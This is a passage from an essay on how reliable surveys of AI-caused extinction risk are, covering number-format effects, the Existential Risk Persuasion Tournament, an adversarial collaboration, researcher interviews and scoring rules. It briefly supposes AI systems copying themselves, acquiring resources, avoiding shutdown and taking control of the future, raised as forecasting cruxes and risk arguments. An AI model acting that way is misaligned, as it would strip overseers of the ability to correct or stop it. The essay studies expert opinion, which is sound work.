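Answers at the ends of the scale can be suspect too. One example is the surplus of 0% and 100% answers about how much AI progress would have been lost with half the funding, half the researcher effort and so on. Taken literally, 100% means that half the money would have bought no progress, and hardly anyone who works in AI can believe that. Perhaps some people gave the share of progress that would have remained instead of the share lost. If so, two researchers who both thought money made no difference could have answered 0% and 100% because one misread the question, and their average of 50%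 would match neither one's view.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of number format. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, estimated the chances of global catastrophes. The institute also surveyed members of the public with college degrees, and it tried two ways of asking them how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100.

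Some of the graduates gave the chance of humanity ending this century as a percentage, and their median was 5%, or 1 in 20. Others first read the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than the first group's median and 50 times smaller than the odds they had read for death by lightning.

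Accounts of the experiment differ on which danger the graduates were estimating. Grace and colleagues describe it as a question about existential risks from AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), presents both medians as estimates of human extinction and mentions no cause. The post appears to be right about these two figures, so they would cover nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes as well as AI. The graduates' 5% and the AI researchers' 5% would then refer to different events, which is a small reason to be cautious about reading much into the number.

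People see percentages in election forecasts and weather reports, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, and odds of one in a large number in talk about lotteries. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that people who think extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely give wildly different numbers depending on the format. To this commenter, 0.1% sounds like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 like a high one, though they are equal.

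Another commenter thought the examples mattered more than the odds format, and offered a small bet on it. The experiment can't settle this, because the institute changed both at once.

| | No examples of rare events | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | Unknown |
| Answer as 1 in X | Unknown | 1 in 15 million |

The second commenter also sketched an experiment that would fill the gaps. One group would read about rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and answer in percentages. Another would read only about more common events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident over a lifetime, and answer in odds. Tiny answers would suggest an effect of the examples if they came from the first group, and of the odds format if they came from the second.

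### Whether AI researchers would do the same

Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents, though they think expertise and quantitative training may weaken it. Grace defends the 5% at more length, with several arguments, some much stronger than others.

One of her arguments is that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 and would be unlikely to enter 5. This seems right about people who have such a number in mind, and some people do enter numbers that small when they are able to. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an analysis of the institute's tournament, leaves out the forecasters who answered zero and finds that the most optimistic 5% of the rest put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1 in 80 million a year or less.

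But half of the college graduates who answered in percentages gave 5% or more, while half of a similar group gave 1 in 15 million or less. Most of them probably had no number in mind before they saw the answer box. If a person has only a sense that extinction is very unlikely, 5 may be the first number she thinks of. Grace's argument does not apply to her, because she has no smaller number in mind to misreport.

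Grace also asks what the larger answers would mean if 5% stands for less than 1%. Does 10% stand for less than 2%, and what does 50% stand for? Almost half of the respondents to the general wording gave 10% or more, and they can't all have meant something minuscule, so dividing every answer by some large number would not correct the survey. A mixture is harder to rule out. Some researchers may be seriously worried and mean their 10% or 30%, while others are hardly worried and pick 5% as a comfortable answer. Grace thinks it would be strange if many true estimates were above 10% and few were around 5%, but it would not be so strange on a subject that divides people this much.

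Grace points out that people who had thought more gave no lower numbers, but this may be because worried people read more. Years of reading about AI also give a person no particular practice with small probabilities. Someone can follow the debate about extinction closely without ever comparing its probability with that of being struck by lightning. Everyone in the AI Impacts survey answered in percentages, so comparing those who had thought more with those who had thought less can't show what either group would have said in odds.

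When Grace wrote in 2025, she knew of only one observation of the effect, and it was so extreme that she thought it premature to rely on it. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said the institute was surprised too. The employee guessed that the effect on the tournament's experts was smaller because most of them had "considered pre-existing views" that left less room for the format to matter. That explanation applies poorly to the AI Impacts survey, where only about 41% of respondents reported having thought enough to have views of their own.

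As the first commenter replied, a smaller effect could still be large. If the format changed AI researchers' answers by a factor only a thousandth as large as the one for the graduates, 5% would become 1 in 15,000.

A replication would be more useful than further argument. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's plan for research after the tournament, includes better methods of eliciting low probabilities. In the discussion under the 2025 forum post, an author of the institute's report on its expert panel calls the effect a measurement problem in low-probability forecasting, distinct from the wording of questions in general. The author adds that the panel includes tests of framing, with results to follow. Until such results cover AI researchers' answers about extinction, Grace's arguments make a 750,000-fold shift among her respondents very hard to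 believe, but they are much weaker evidence against a tenfold shift, which would turn 5% into 1 in 200.

### Which answer is nearer the truth

The lower number isn't necessarily better. A list of rare events suggests what kind of number the survey team expects, just as a percentage box suggests an answer between 1 and 99. Someone who has just read that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 may feel that the end of the world must be less likely than that, without having thought about that risk at all.

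Rough arithmetic suggests that the graduates' odds were too low. A chance of 1 in 15 million over the 78 years to 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year. At that rate, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses, so a thousandfold advantage is a lot to assume. This doesn't show that 5% is right, only that the examples did not lead people to a more careful estimate of extinction from all causes.

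The tournament's superforecasters are a better guide than either group of graduates, since the institute chose them for their accuracy. Their median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, which is a fifth of the answer from graduates asked for a percentage and 150,000 times the answer from those asked for odds. But they had built their records on questions that resolve within about two years, and they also answered in percentages, so the format may have influenced their answers too.

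Neither format is reliable on its own, and the best procedure would probably use both. After a respondent types 5%, the software could show her that this is 1 in 20, or about 15,000 times the chance of being killed by lightning, and ask whether she wants to change it. Some people would cut their answer to almost nothing. Others would keep it, and their 5% would then be much more likely than before to reflect a considered belief.

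### The median and the mean

Fifty-fifty answers and badly scaled small numbers do their damage in different places.

In 2023, 53% of the respondents to the general extinction wording answered less than 10%. If every one of them really meant something like 1 in 15 million, the median would fall from 5% to practically zero. The mean would change much less, because small answers contribute little to it. If none of these respondents answered more than 5%, they contribute at most 0.53 × 5, or about 2.7 points, to the mean of 16.2%, so it would still be at least 13.5%. Grace makes a milder version of this point, writing that many of the 0% and 1% answers might be better as tiny fractions, and that this is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean.

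If people can't express small probabilities, the median may be unreliable, and if 50 often means "I don't know", the mean may be too. Reporting both figures doesn't help much if both problems exist.

The factor of 750,000 compares medians, and the factor for means would be far smaller. If even one graduate in a hundred answered "1 in 2" in the odds format, the mean of that group would be at least 0.5%, which is 75,000 times its median. The factor also doesn't show how much a typical person's answer would have changed. If 51 people in a group of 100 answer 5% and 49 answer practically zero, the median is 5%. If a change of format led just two of the 51 to answer practically zero, the median would fall to practically zero even though the other 98 answers stayed the same. The real answers were surely more spread out than this, since people who want a small percentage can type 1 or 2, but the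 full distributions would be a better guide to the effect than one ratio.

Multiplying the probability of extinction by the size of the loss calls for something like the mean survey answer, and most of that mean comes from the minority who gave high answers. For this calculation, whether low answers mean 5% or 0.0001% therefore matters less than whether the people who answered 30% or 50% had reasons for doing so.

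### A round number from someone who has thought hard

Geoffrey Hinton shared a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI and has warned about its dangers for years. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* (2026). He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He had earlier said on CNN that anybody who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

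Hinton had reasons for his view long before *Newsnight* asked him. He can list ways an AI might do it, such as designing viruses or carrying out cyberattacks, and he is unsure because people have never before created anything that might soon be smarter than they are. Yet his 10% is as round as any number in the AI Impacts data, and he could have called 5% or 20% "not unreasonable" about as well. So a 10% answer in the survey is no evidence that the respondent hadn't thought about the question, and a respondent who has thought about it may still have no way to choose between 10% and nearby numbers.

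It is hard to imagine Hinton, who has reasons for his view, settling on 1 in 15 million because an interviewer had mentioned lightning first. If the college graduates had held views as firm as his, their answers might have changed between the two formats only from 5% to 2%, or from 10% to 1 in 30, and the result would have surprised the institute much less.

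## What changes when experts deliberate or meet arguments

If AI researchers' answers are offhand, giving them time, information and other people to argue with should change their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this kind of deliberation twice, first with 169 forecasters over four months and then with 22 people over eight weeks. Other researchers have presented arguments about AI risk in interviews of up to an hour or in short polls. In the two long studies, most participants changed their answers little, but these participants were very different from the typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey.

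### Four months of discussion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. In the first, everybody forecast privately. Later they worked in teams on an online platform, where they explained their forecasts, commented on other people's explanations and revised their own numbers. Cash prizes went to those whose teammates found their explanations most useful.

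The institute spent about six months on definitions, and its definition of an AI-caused catastrophe was about three pages long. It also asked about extinction separately, so participants didn't have to decide whether living comfortably under machine rule counted as a catastrophe.

The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% in the private first stage to 0.38% by the end. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave these figures in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

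Whether that is a lot of movement depends on the measure. The gap between the groups roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. As a ratio, the experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times, which Karger describes as a tenfold difference both before and after. Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts. If each group had learned from the other, we would expect the medians to move toward each other.

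It is also unclear whether the discussion caused the experts' median to fall. Karger says more people were paying attention to AI safety at the time, which may have reassured the experts. The change is statistically significant if we treat the forecasts as independent, but he distrusts that result because so much else was going on. The study had no comparison group of experts who answered twice without discussion in between.

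Dropout may also have moved the median. A commenter on the institute's announcement points out that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If eleven experts begin with answers of 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 30%, the median is 6%. If the people who answered 0.5, 5, 8, 15, 20 and 30% then leave, the remaining answers are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10%, and the median is 3%, although nobody has changed their mind. Karger agrees that dropout is a big problem for measuring change, but he trusts the final medians, partly because he thinks the people who left would not have moved much. In the example, though, the median falls because of what those people believed when they left, whether or not they would have moved later.

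The tournament's first report, Karger et al.'s *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), describes "minimal convergence" across all its subjects. The experts halved their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, which was one of the larger changes.

### Why so few people moved

Karger read the discussions as they happened and found them uneven. In some, one person pointed out a fact that another had forgotten, and the other revised the forecast. In others, an expert relied on the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* has a table of his personal probabilities for various catastrophes, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and neither side got any further. Someone who has adopted Ord's figure may give it every time she is asked, with few reasons beyond her trust in Ord, so a stable answer can still be poorly examined.

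Several participants commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said they had engaged less than they intended because everything took so long. Feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the question, and their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that anyone can change their mind on such complex subjects in a comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a participant wrote that only about a third of the group had joined the discussion.

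Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants' forecasts failed to converge because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views. If participants had adjusted their probabilities in proportion to the strength of each new piece of evidence, four months of exchanging evidence should have brought them closer together. Karger and colleagues think this bias was stronger for distant dates such as 2100, because forecasters ran less risk of embarrassment when nobody would be around to check their answers. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

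Long-range and short-range forecasts could also differ for a good reason. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the end of the century. Karger compares the situation to standing near the start of a curve that might stay flat or grow exponentially. The two curves look much the same at first, so people who expect different ones disagree little about the near term and get little new evidence to settle their long-term disagreement.

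The tournament's discussions may also have come too late to show how deliberation changes offhand answers. One participant's notes show that a single first-stage forecast about pandemics took roughly 90 minutes, while respondents to the AI Impacts survey have well under a minute for each number. If many tournament participants spent anything like 90 minutes on a forecast, they had done much of their thinking before the first median was calculated, and the small changes afterwards don't show how far a hurried answer would have moved.

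For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute planned to give about a hundred experts a survey, perhaps followed by a second one, without months of online discussion. Karger reasoned that initial forecasts were worth having, since people in the tournament had barely changed theirs by the end. The same argument would support the AI Impacts survey only if its respondents' first answers were as careful as those in the tournament, which seems unlikely.

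### Different numbers for different dangers

The tournament provides a check on stock answers, because the same people estimated the probability of several ways humanity might die out. Someone who gives the same small number for every remote disaster isn't telling us much about AI. The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Their figure for AI was 38 times their figure for engineered pathogens, so they evidently weren't using one default number.

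But participants who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for nuclear war and pathogens. Some people may be more pessimistic in general, and others may believe that civilization is fragile. Karger adds that people may expect advances in AI to make the other dangers worse, which would be a good reason for the answers to be correlated. He does not think the data can separate general pessimism from a belief that the world's risks are connected.

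### Eight weeks on one question

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested another reason the tournament changed few minds. He thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The institute's next study dealt only with AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

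*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which took place in April and May 2023. The sceptical side had eleven people, nine of them superforecasters, who had given very low probabilities of extinction caused by AI in the tournament. The concerned side had eleven experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of them, and the rest came through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible and have long worried about AI.

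For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and joined video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The project recommended spending about ten minutes even on a "flash forecast", its quickest kind.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. This is narrower than the "severe disempowerment" in the AI Impacts question. The results of the two long studies are not quite comparable with each other either, because the tournament figures are for extinction alone.

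| Study | Group | First median | Last median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Sceptical participants | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each side moved towards the other by about a fifth of its own starting estimate. At the end, the concerned group's estimate of the risk was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Some of the movement had causes other than the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they were reassured because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after GPT-4 came out.

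The project's results count against Alexander's explanation. Participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in follow-up surveys. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the disagreement was not caused by a lack of engagement or understanding. Karger notes that a critic can always ask for more hours, but he sees no sign that a thousand hours would have produced agreement.

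The sceptics seem to have had fairly firm views before the eight weeks began. The institute chose them because they had given very low forecasts in the tournament, which had closed about five months earlier. When people are chosen for an extreme answer that was partly chance, they usually give a less extreme one the next time. Random answers should therefore have drifted back towards the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The sceptics' median first answer in April 2023 was 0.10%, for an event slightly broader than extinction.

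### Where the two sides agreed

The sceptics were much more worried about the distant future. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a 50% fall in population and a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics' median probability was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability for this was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%.

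The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, and some thought that an AI without strong physical abilities would have trouble causing the worst outcomes.

The same sceptics who put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% put the probability of severe harm over a thousand years at 30%, 250 times as high. These answers are consistent if the sceptics expect slow change and count lesser disasters as severe harm. Someone who habitually answered "very unlikely" to any question about AI and doom would have given that answer to both questions.

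Quoting a single number can also leave out much of what respondents believe. Sceptics in this study thought AI would go badly wrong with a probability of nearly one in three, though probably not in their grandchildren's lifetimes. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying would call for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, events that would change their estimates if they did or didn't happen by 2030. This is a demanding test of whether someone has reasons for an estimate. A researcher who estimates a 10% risk because AI systems might resist being shut down should be able to say what her estimate would be if, after years of testing, none of them did.

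These answers have to obey a rule of probability. Let U be the catastrophe and C the crux event. Then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C).

Today's estimate must be the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful crux with a concerned participant who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and a reassuring event a 20% chance. If the event happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. If she had said that either result would make her more worried, her 25% would already have been too low.

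For at least half of the participants in each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question at least 5 to 10% as informative as hearing from an all-knowing oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. They say it is hard to judge whether this is a lot, since they know of no earlier project that applied the measure to AI. But an event can be informative to one group and useless to the other. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

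One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The rule above implies that their estimate would fall only to about 0.09% without such a finding. The concerned group would become less worried if nobody had found such abilities by 2030.

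On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, though widely discussed, were weak cruxes. Participants therefore had specific ideas about what would change their minds, but expected very little of it to happen soon.

The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, and pointed out that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous behavior before they worried much about it. Rosenberg and colleagues think such differences in worldview explain much of the disagreement. If they are right, a researcher's answer to the extinction question may rest on an outlook she has held for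 decades, even if she has spent little time on AI risk itself.

### An hour with the arguments

Few AI researchers will spend 80 hours on this subject. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, tested the effect of something closer to an ordinary conversation. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, choosing 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the previous year. Those 92 came from nearly the same population as the AI Impacts sample, unlike most participants in the institute's studies.

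*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes the method for the first eleven interviews. Gates emailed researchers, paid those who took part and talked to them over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes, laying out reasons to worry about the long-term risks of AI and asking for their reactions. The invitation asked for their views on AI and the future of the field, and did not mention AI safety. Even so, Gates says the response rate was very low, which biased the sample toward friendly people.

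The *AI Risk Discussions* website has the transcripts of 83 interviews, along with a quantitative analysis. The transcripts show how researchers reply when someone puts an argument to them directly, which a survey that asks only for numbers can't do. The interviewer may have affected those replies, though, since a person who has just spent half an hour listening politely to reasons for concern may agree with more of them than she will the following week.

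Anyone could search the transcripts for signs of prior thought. A researcher who meets an argument with a prepared objection, and explains which version would be more convincing, probably had a view before the call, while one who says "I hadn't thought about that" probably did not. Reading 83 conversations this way would give an estimate of prior thought that doesn't depend on people rating their own preparation, as the AI Impacts scale does.

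*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety concepts, their main objections and their reactions to safety arguments. The experts' beliefs fell into clusters. A single survey can show whether people who know the arguments hold different beliefs from those who don't, but, as with the AI Impacts comparison by prior thought, people may have learned the arguments because they were already worried.

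AI Impacts ran a small experiment of its own after Katja Grace and Nathan Young collected *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The first argument on the list goes roughly like this:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. Nobody will work out how to give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
3. The systems will be very capable, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.
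4. AI will therefore control the future, in ways that are bad for people in the long run.

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts showed members of the American public arguments that AI is risky and asked how they felt about them. AI Impacts calls the work a "small and scrappy poll" without careful analysis or error checking, and says it ran the poll four times because the results were confusing.

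PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, reports that when people read counterarguments alongside the arguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. When the team removed the counterarguments, people were slightly more likely to raise it, by 1.3% on average. The summary also reports that both people's answers and how much they changed their minds depended on whether they used a text box, a slider or buttons.

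If those results are right, the changes in people's views depended on what they read as well as on who they were. A rise in concern after reading only one side's case would therefore show very little about whether people's first answers were considered. The effect of the answer box is even harder to deal with, because anyone who measures how far people move has to choose some kind of box.

### Moving the number and moving the belief

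The college graduates' estimates of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. According to Karger, these were the same people answering again after the institute had shown them eight or ten probabilities of unlikely events. Their median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, while the AI experts' median fell by a factor of two over four months of discussion.

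The institute then ran a follow-up with the smallest probabilities removed from the list. Several people now picked the smallest number left. They seem to have wanted to say that AI would almost certainly not kill everyone, whatever number expressed that best. If so, their belief stayed much the same between the two surveys, and the list changed only the number they gave for it.

In the interview, Karger demonstrated the same thing on a question with a known answer, an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that allergies probably kill more people than lightning does and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

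Her first answer was offhand, and she changed it by a factor of more than fourteen within a minute. She already knew about stings and lightning but lacked a point of comparison, which debating the dangers of bees would not have given her. Perhaps AI researchers could improve their extinction estimates through comparisons too, although nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. Karger cautions that researchers don't yet know whether thinking hard about probabilities this low gives better estimates than answering quickly.

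The months of discussion in the tournament probably did little to correct errors of this kind. Participants argued about whether AI could kill everyone, but they gave their estimates as percentages both before and after. If the percentage format made an estimate ten times too high, the estimate might have stayed too high however much they argued about AI.

### Settled or dug in

The small changes in the two long studies have at least two possible explanations. The participants may have had considered beliefs that had already survived most of the arguments they met, or entrenched beliefs that no argument could have moved. Defining a considered belief as a view that someone would keep after thinking about it doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since a stubborn person would also keep her view.

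Participants in the collaboration behaved in some ways like people with settled beliefs. They understood their opponents, gave very different answers for different periods and named events that would change their minds. They also put in many hours, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their answers.

On the other hand, the institute recruited them as representatives of two camps, and someone who joins as a sceptic may feel that she should remain one. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. They think the more likely reason is that people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only in response to surprising news, but they also mention that people might simply defer to their peers. If so, a person's belief could be very stable as long as their peers agree.

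Stable forecasts can also be inaccurate. The superforecasters changed their forecasts less than the AI experts did in the tournament, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters especially underestimated short-term AI progress.

Neither reading transfers easily to the AI Impacts survey, because the people who agreed to spend tens of hours arguing about the end of humanity had unusual reasons for doing so. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and says that some of the most worried may have stayed away to spend the time reducing the risks instead. He also remembers three superforecasters who refused because they thought the dangers were too small to be worth forecasting.

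The studies make it harder to claim that careful thought would reduce the 5% to almost nothing. After four months, the tournament's AI experts still gave extinction alone a median probability of 3% by 2100, close to the AI Impacts respondents' 5% for a broader event. But the superforecasters had the same arguments available and ended at 0.38%, and the sceptics in the collaboration ended at 0.12%. People who think carefully can reach very different answers, and we don't know which a typical machine learning researcher would move towards.

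### The missing experiment

None of these studies tracked ordinary AI researchers from a quick answer to a considered one and compared them with a control group of similar researchers. The tournament and the collaboration recorded first and last answers but had no control group. Gates spoke to suitable people but had no first answers to compare with. The AI Impacts polls involved the public.

An experiment that combined the missing pieces could begin with the existing survey. AI Impacts already has the addresses, the questions and a way of assigning people at random. After the usual questionnaire, the team could divide those who agreed to continue into three groups:

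- A control group answers the same questions again a few weeks later, with nothing in between.
- A reflection group first spends an hour writing down its own reasons for higher and lower answers, without reading anyone else's.
- An argument group first spends the hour reading the best cases for and against worrying.

The second and third groups differ because reflection brings out considerations people already have, while persuasion adds new ones. A researcher who raises her estimate after reading a good argument may have had a considered belief beforehand and learned something new. If she changes it after an hour of thinking, without new information, her first answer can't have drawn on everything she knew.

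| What happens to the answers | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The control group's individual answers change a lot | Much of any single answer is noise, even if the median is stable |
| The control group is steady and the reflection group moves | First answers left out things that respondents already knew |
| Only the argument group moves | Respondents had views, but had not met some of the arguments |
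| No group moves | Views are settled or entrenched, or respondents are repeating a stock number |

The team would have to compare each person's answers between rounds, since a steady median can hide individual changes. In the second round, it should also ask a random part of each group to answer in a different format, such as odds instead of percentages. That would help with the last row of the table, since someone repeating a stock number has no reason to convert it correctly.

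The experiment needs a lot of people. Suppose the team wants to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups in the share who answer 10% or more, when about half of researchers do so to begin with. The usual formula for the size of each group is

n ≈ 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 392,

where 1.96 limits false alarms to one in twenty and 0.84 gives a four-in-five chance of catching a real difference. If half of the participants dropped out, as the tournament's experts did, the team would have to start with nearly 800 people in each group, or about 2,350 in all. The whole 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Using each person's first answer as a baseline would reduce the number considerably if the answers were steady, and hardly at all if they were noisy.

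A fourth group would check for an effect of the experiment itself. People who typed 5% may repeat it a few weeks later because they remember it and don't want to look inconsistent. The team could ask some researchers to spend the hour reflecting before they gave any number. If their answers differed from those of the reflection group, answering earlier would be making people stick to their first number.

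## Paying for accuracy

In 2023, AI Impacts paid each respondent $50 for taking part, regardless of accuracy. In a forecasting contest, the prize depends on how the forecast turns out, so a careless answer costs the forecaster money. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists payment that doesn't depend on accuracy among the weaknesses of earlier surveys, including those of AI Impacts. It adds that even people who engage seriously may use a forecasting question to express what they want to happen.

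Paying respondents for accuracy might therefore reduce both carelessness and insincerity. It can't reveal a belief that a respondent doesn't have, but it may give her a reason to form one.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability she stated and what then happened. It is a proper scoring rule if she can expect the most money by stating the probability she really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It sets a penalty of

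(r − o)²,

where r is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an institute pays $100, minus $100 times the penalty, for a forecast of whether an AI system will pass a certain test next year. A researcher believes the chance is 30%.

| Probability she states | Pay if it happens | Pay if it doesn't | Pay she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $70 |
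| 10% | $19 | $99 | $75 |
| 30% | $51 | $91 | $79 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $30 |

She does best by answering 30%. For any belief p, the best answer is p, because the expected penalty for answering r is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Her answer doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the institute paid $100 times the probability she had given to whatever happened, she would expect 70 − 40r dollars, which is highest when she answers 0%.

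The incentive is weak when an answer is close to what the person believes. Someone who believes 30% but answers 35% loses only 25 cents on average, which may not be worth a minute's thought. Someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 15 million chance but answers 5% also loses about 25 cents. So even if extinction forecasts could earn a prize, the Brier score would do little to show whether an answer of 5% stands for a much smaller probability.

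### Forecasts that nobody can settle in time

The scheme fails for questions about extinction, because nobody could collect a prize afterward. A researcher who believes the risk is 20% and reports a probability r would receive 100 × (1 − r²) dollars if humanity survives, and nothing otherwise. Whatever she believed, she would maximize her payment by answering 0%.

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if she is right, so one solution is to pay her in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030. But such a bet resembles a loan at 5% or 6% a year, so a person might accept it because she wants the money now.

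Forecasts for dates decades away have a milder version of the same problem. At 5% interest, $100 in 35 years is worth about $18 today, and the 25 cents that rewarded a more careful answer shrink to less than 5 cents. The prize may also be worth less in some futures than in others. Someone who thinks HLMI would make everybody rich would have little use for $100 if it arrived. She can do better by understating its probability, since that earns her more if HLMI doesn't arrive and she still needs the money.

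Murphy and colleagues therefore mix short-range and long-range questions, and plan to check whether people who do well on the short-range questions have different views on the long-range ones. That would help only if skill at short-range prediction carries over to long-range prediction, which no one can verify until the answers to the long-range questions are known.

### Paying people to predict each other

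Reciprocal scoring uses other people's answers in place of the missing outcome. Two groups forecast the same event separately, and each member's pay depends on how closely she predicts the other group's median. The institute's Persuasion Tournament used this method for its long-range questions. Ezra Karger and colleagues had earlier tried it on questions with known outcomes, where it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring.

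Reciprocal scoring pays people for predicting another group's answer. The idea is that if the other group is careful and has the same evidence, the best way to predict its answer is to think carefully about the question. But strictly speaking, the method measures beliefs about what other people will say. A researcher who believes the risk of extinction is 20% and expects the other group to say 5% earns the most by writing 5%, even if her 20% rests on something she knows and the others don't.

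Respondents could also earn the full payment without thinking about AI. Since 5% is a popular answer, everyone could predict 5% and be paid because the other group had done the same. The method is safer when the survey also asks respondents for their own forecasts, as the tournament did, because a gap between the two numbers then shows that a respondent disagrees with her peers.

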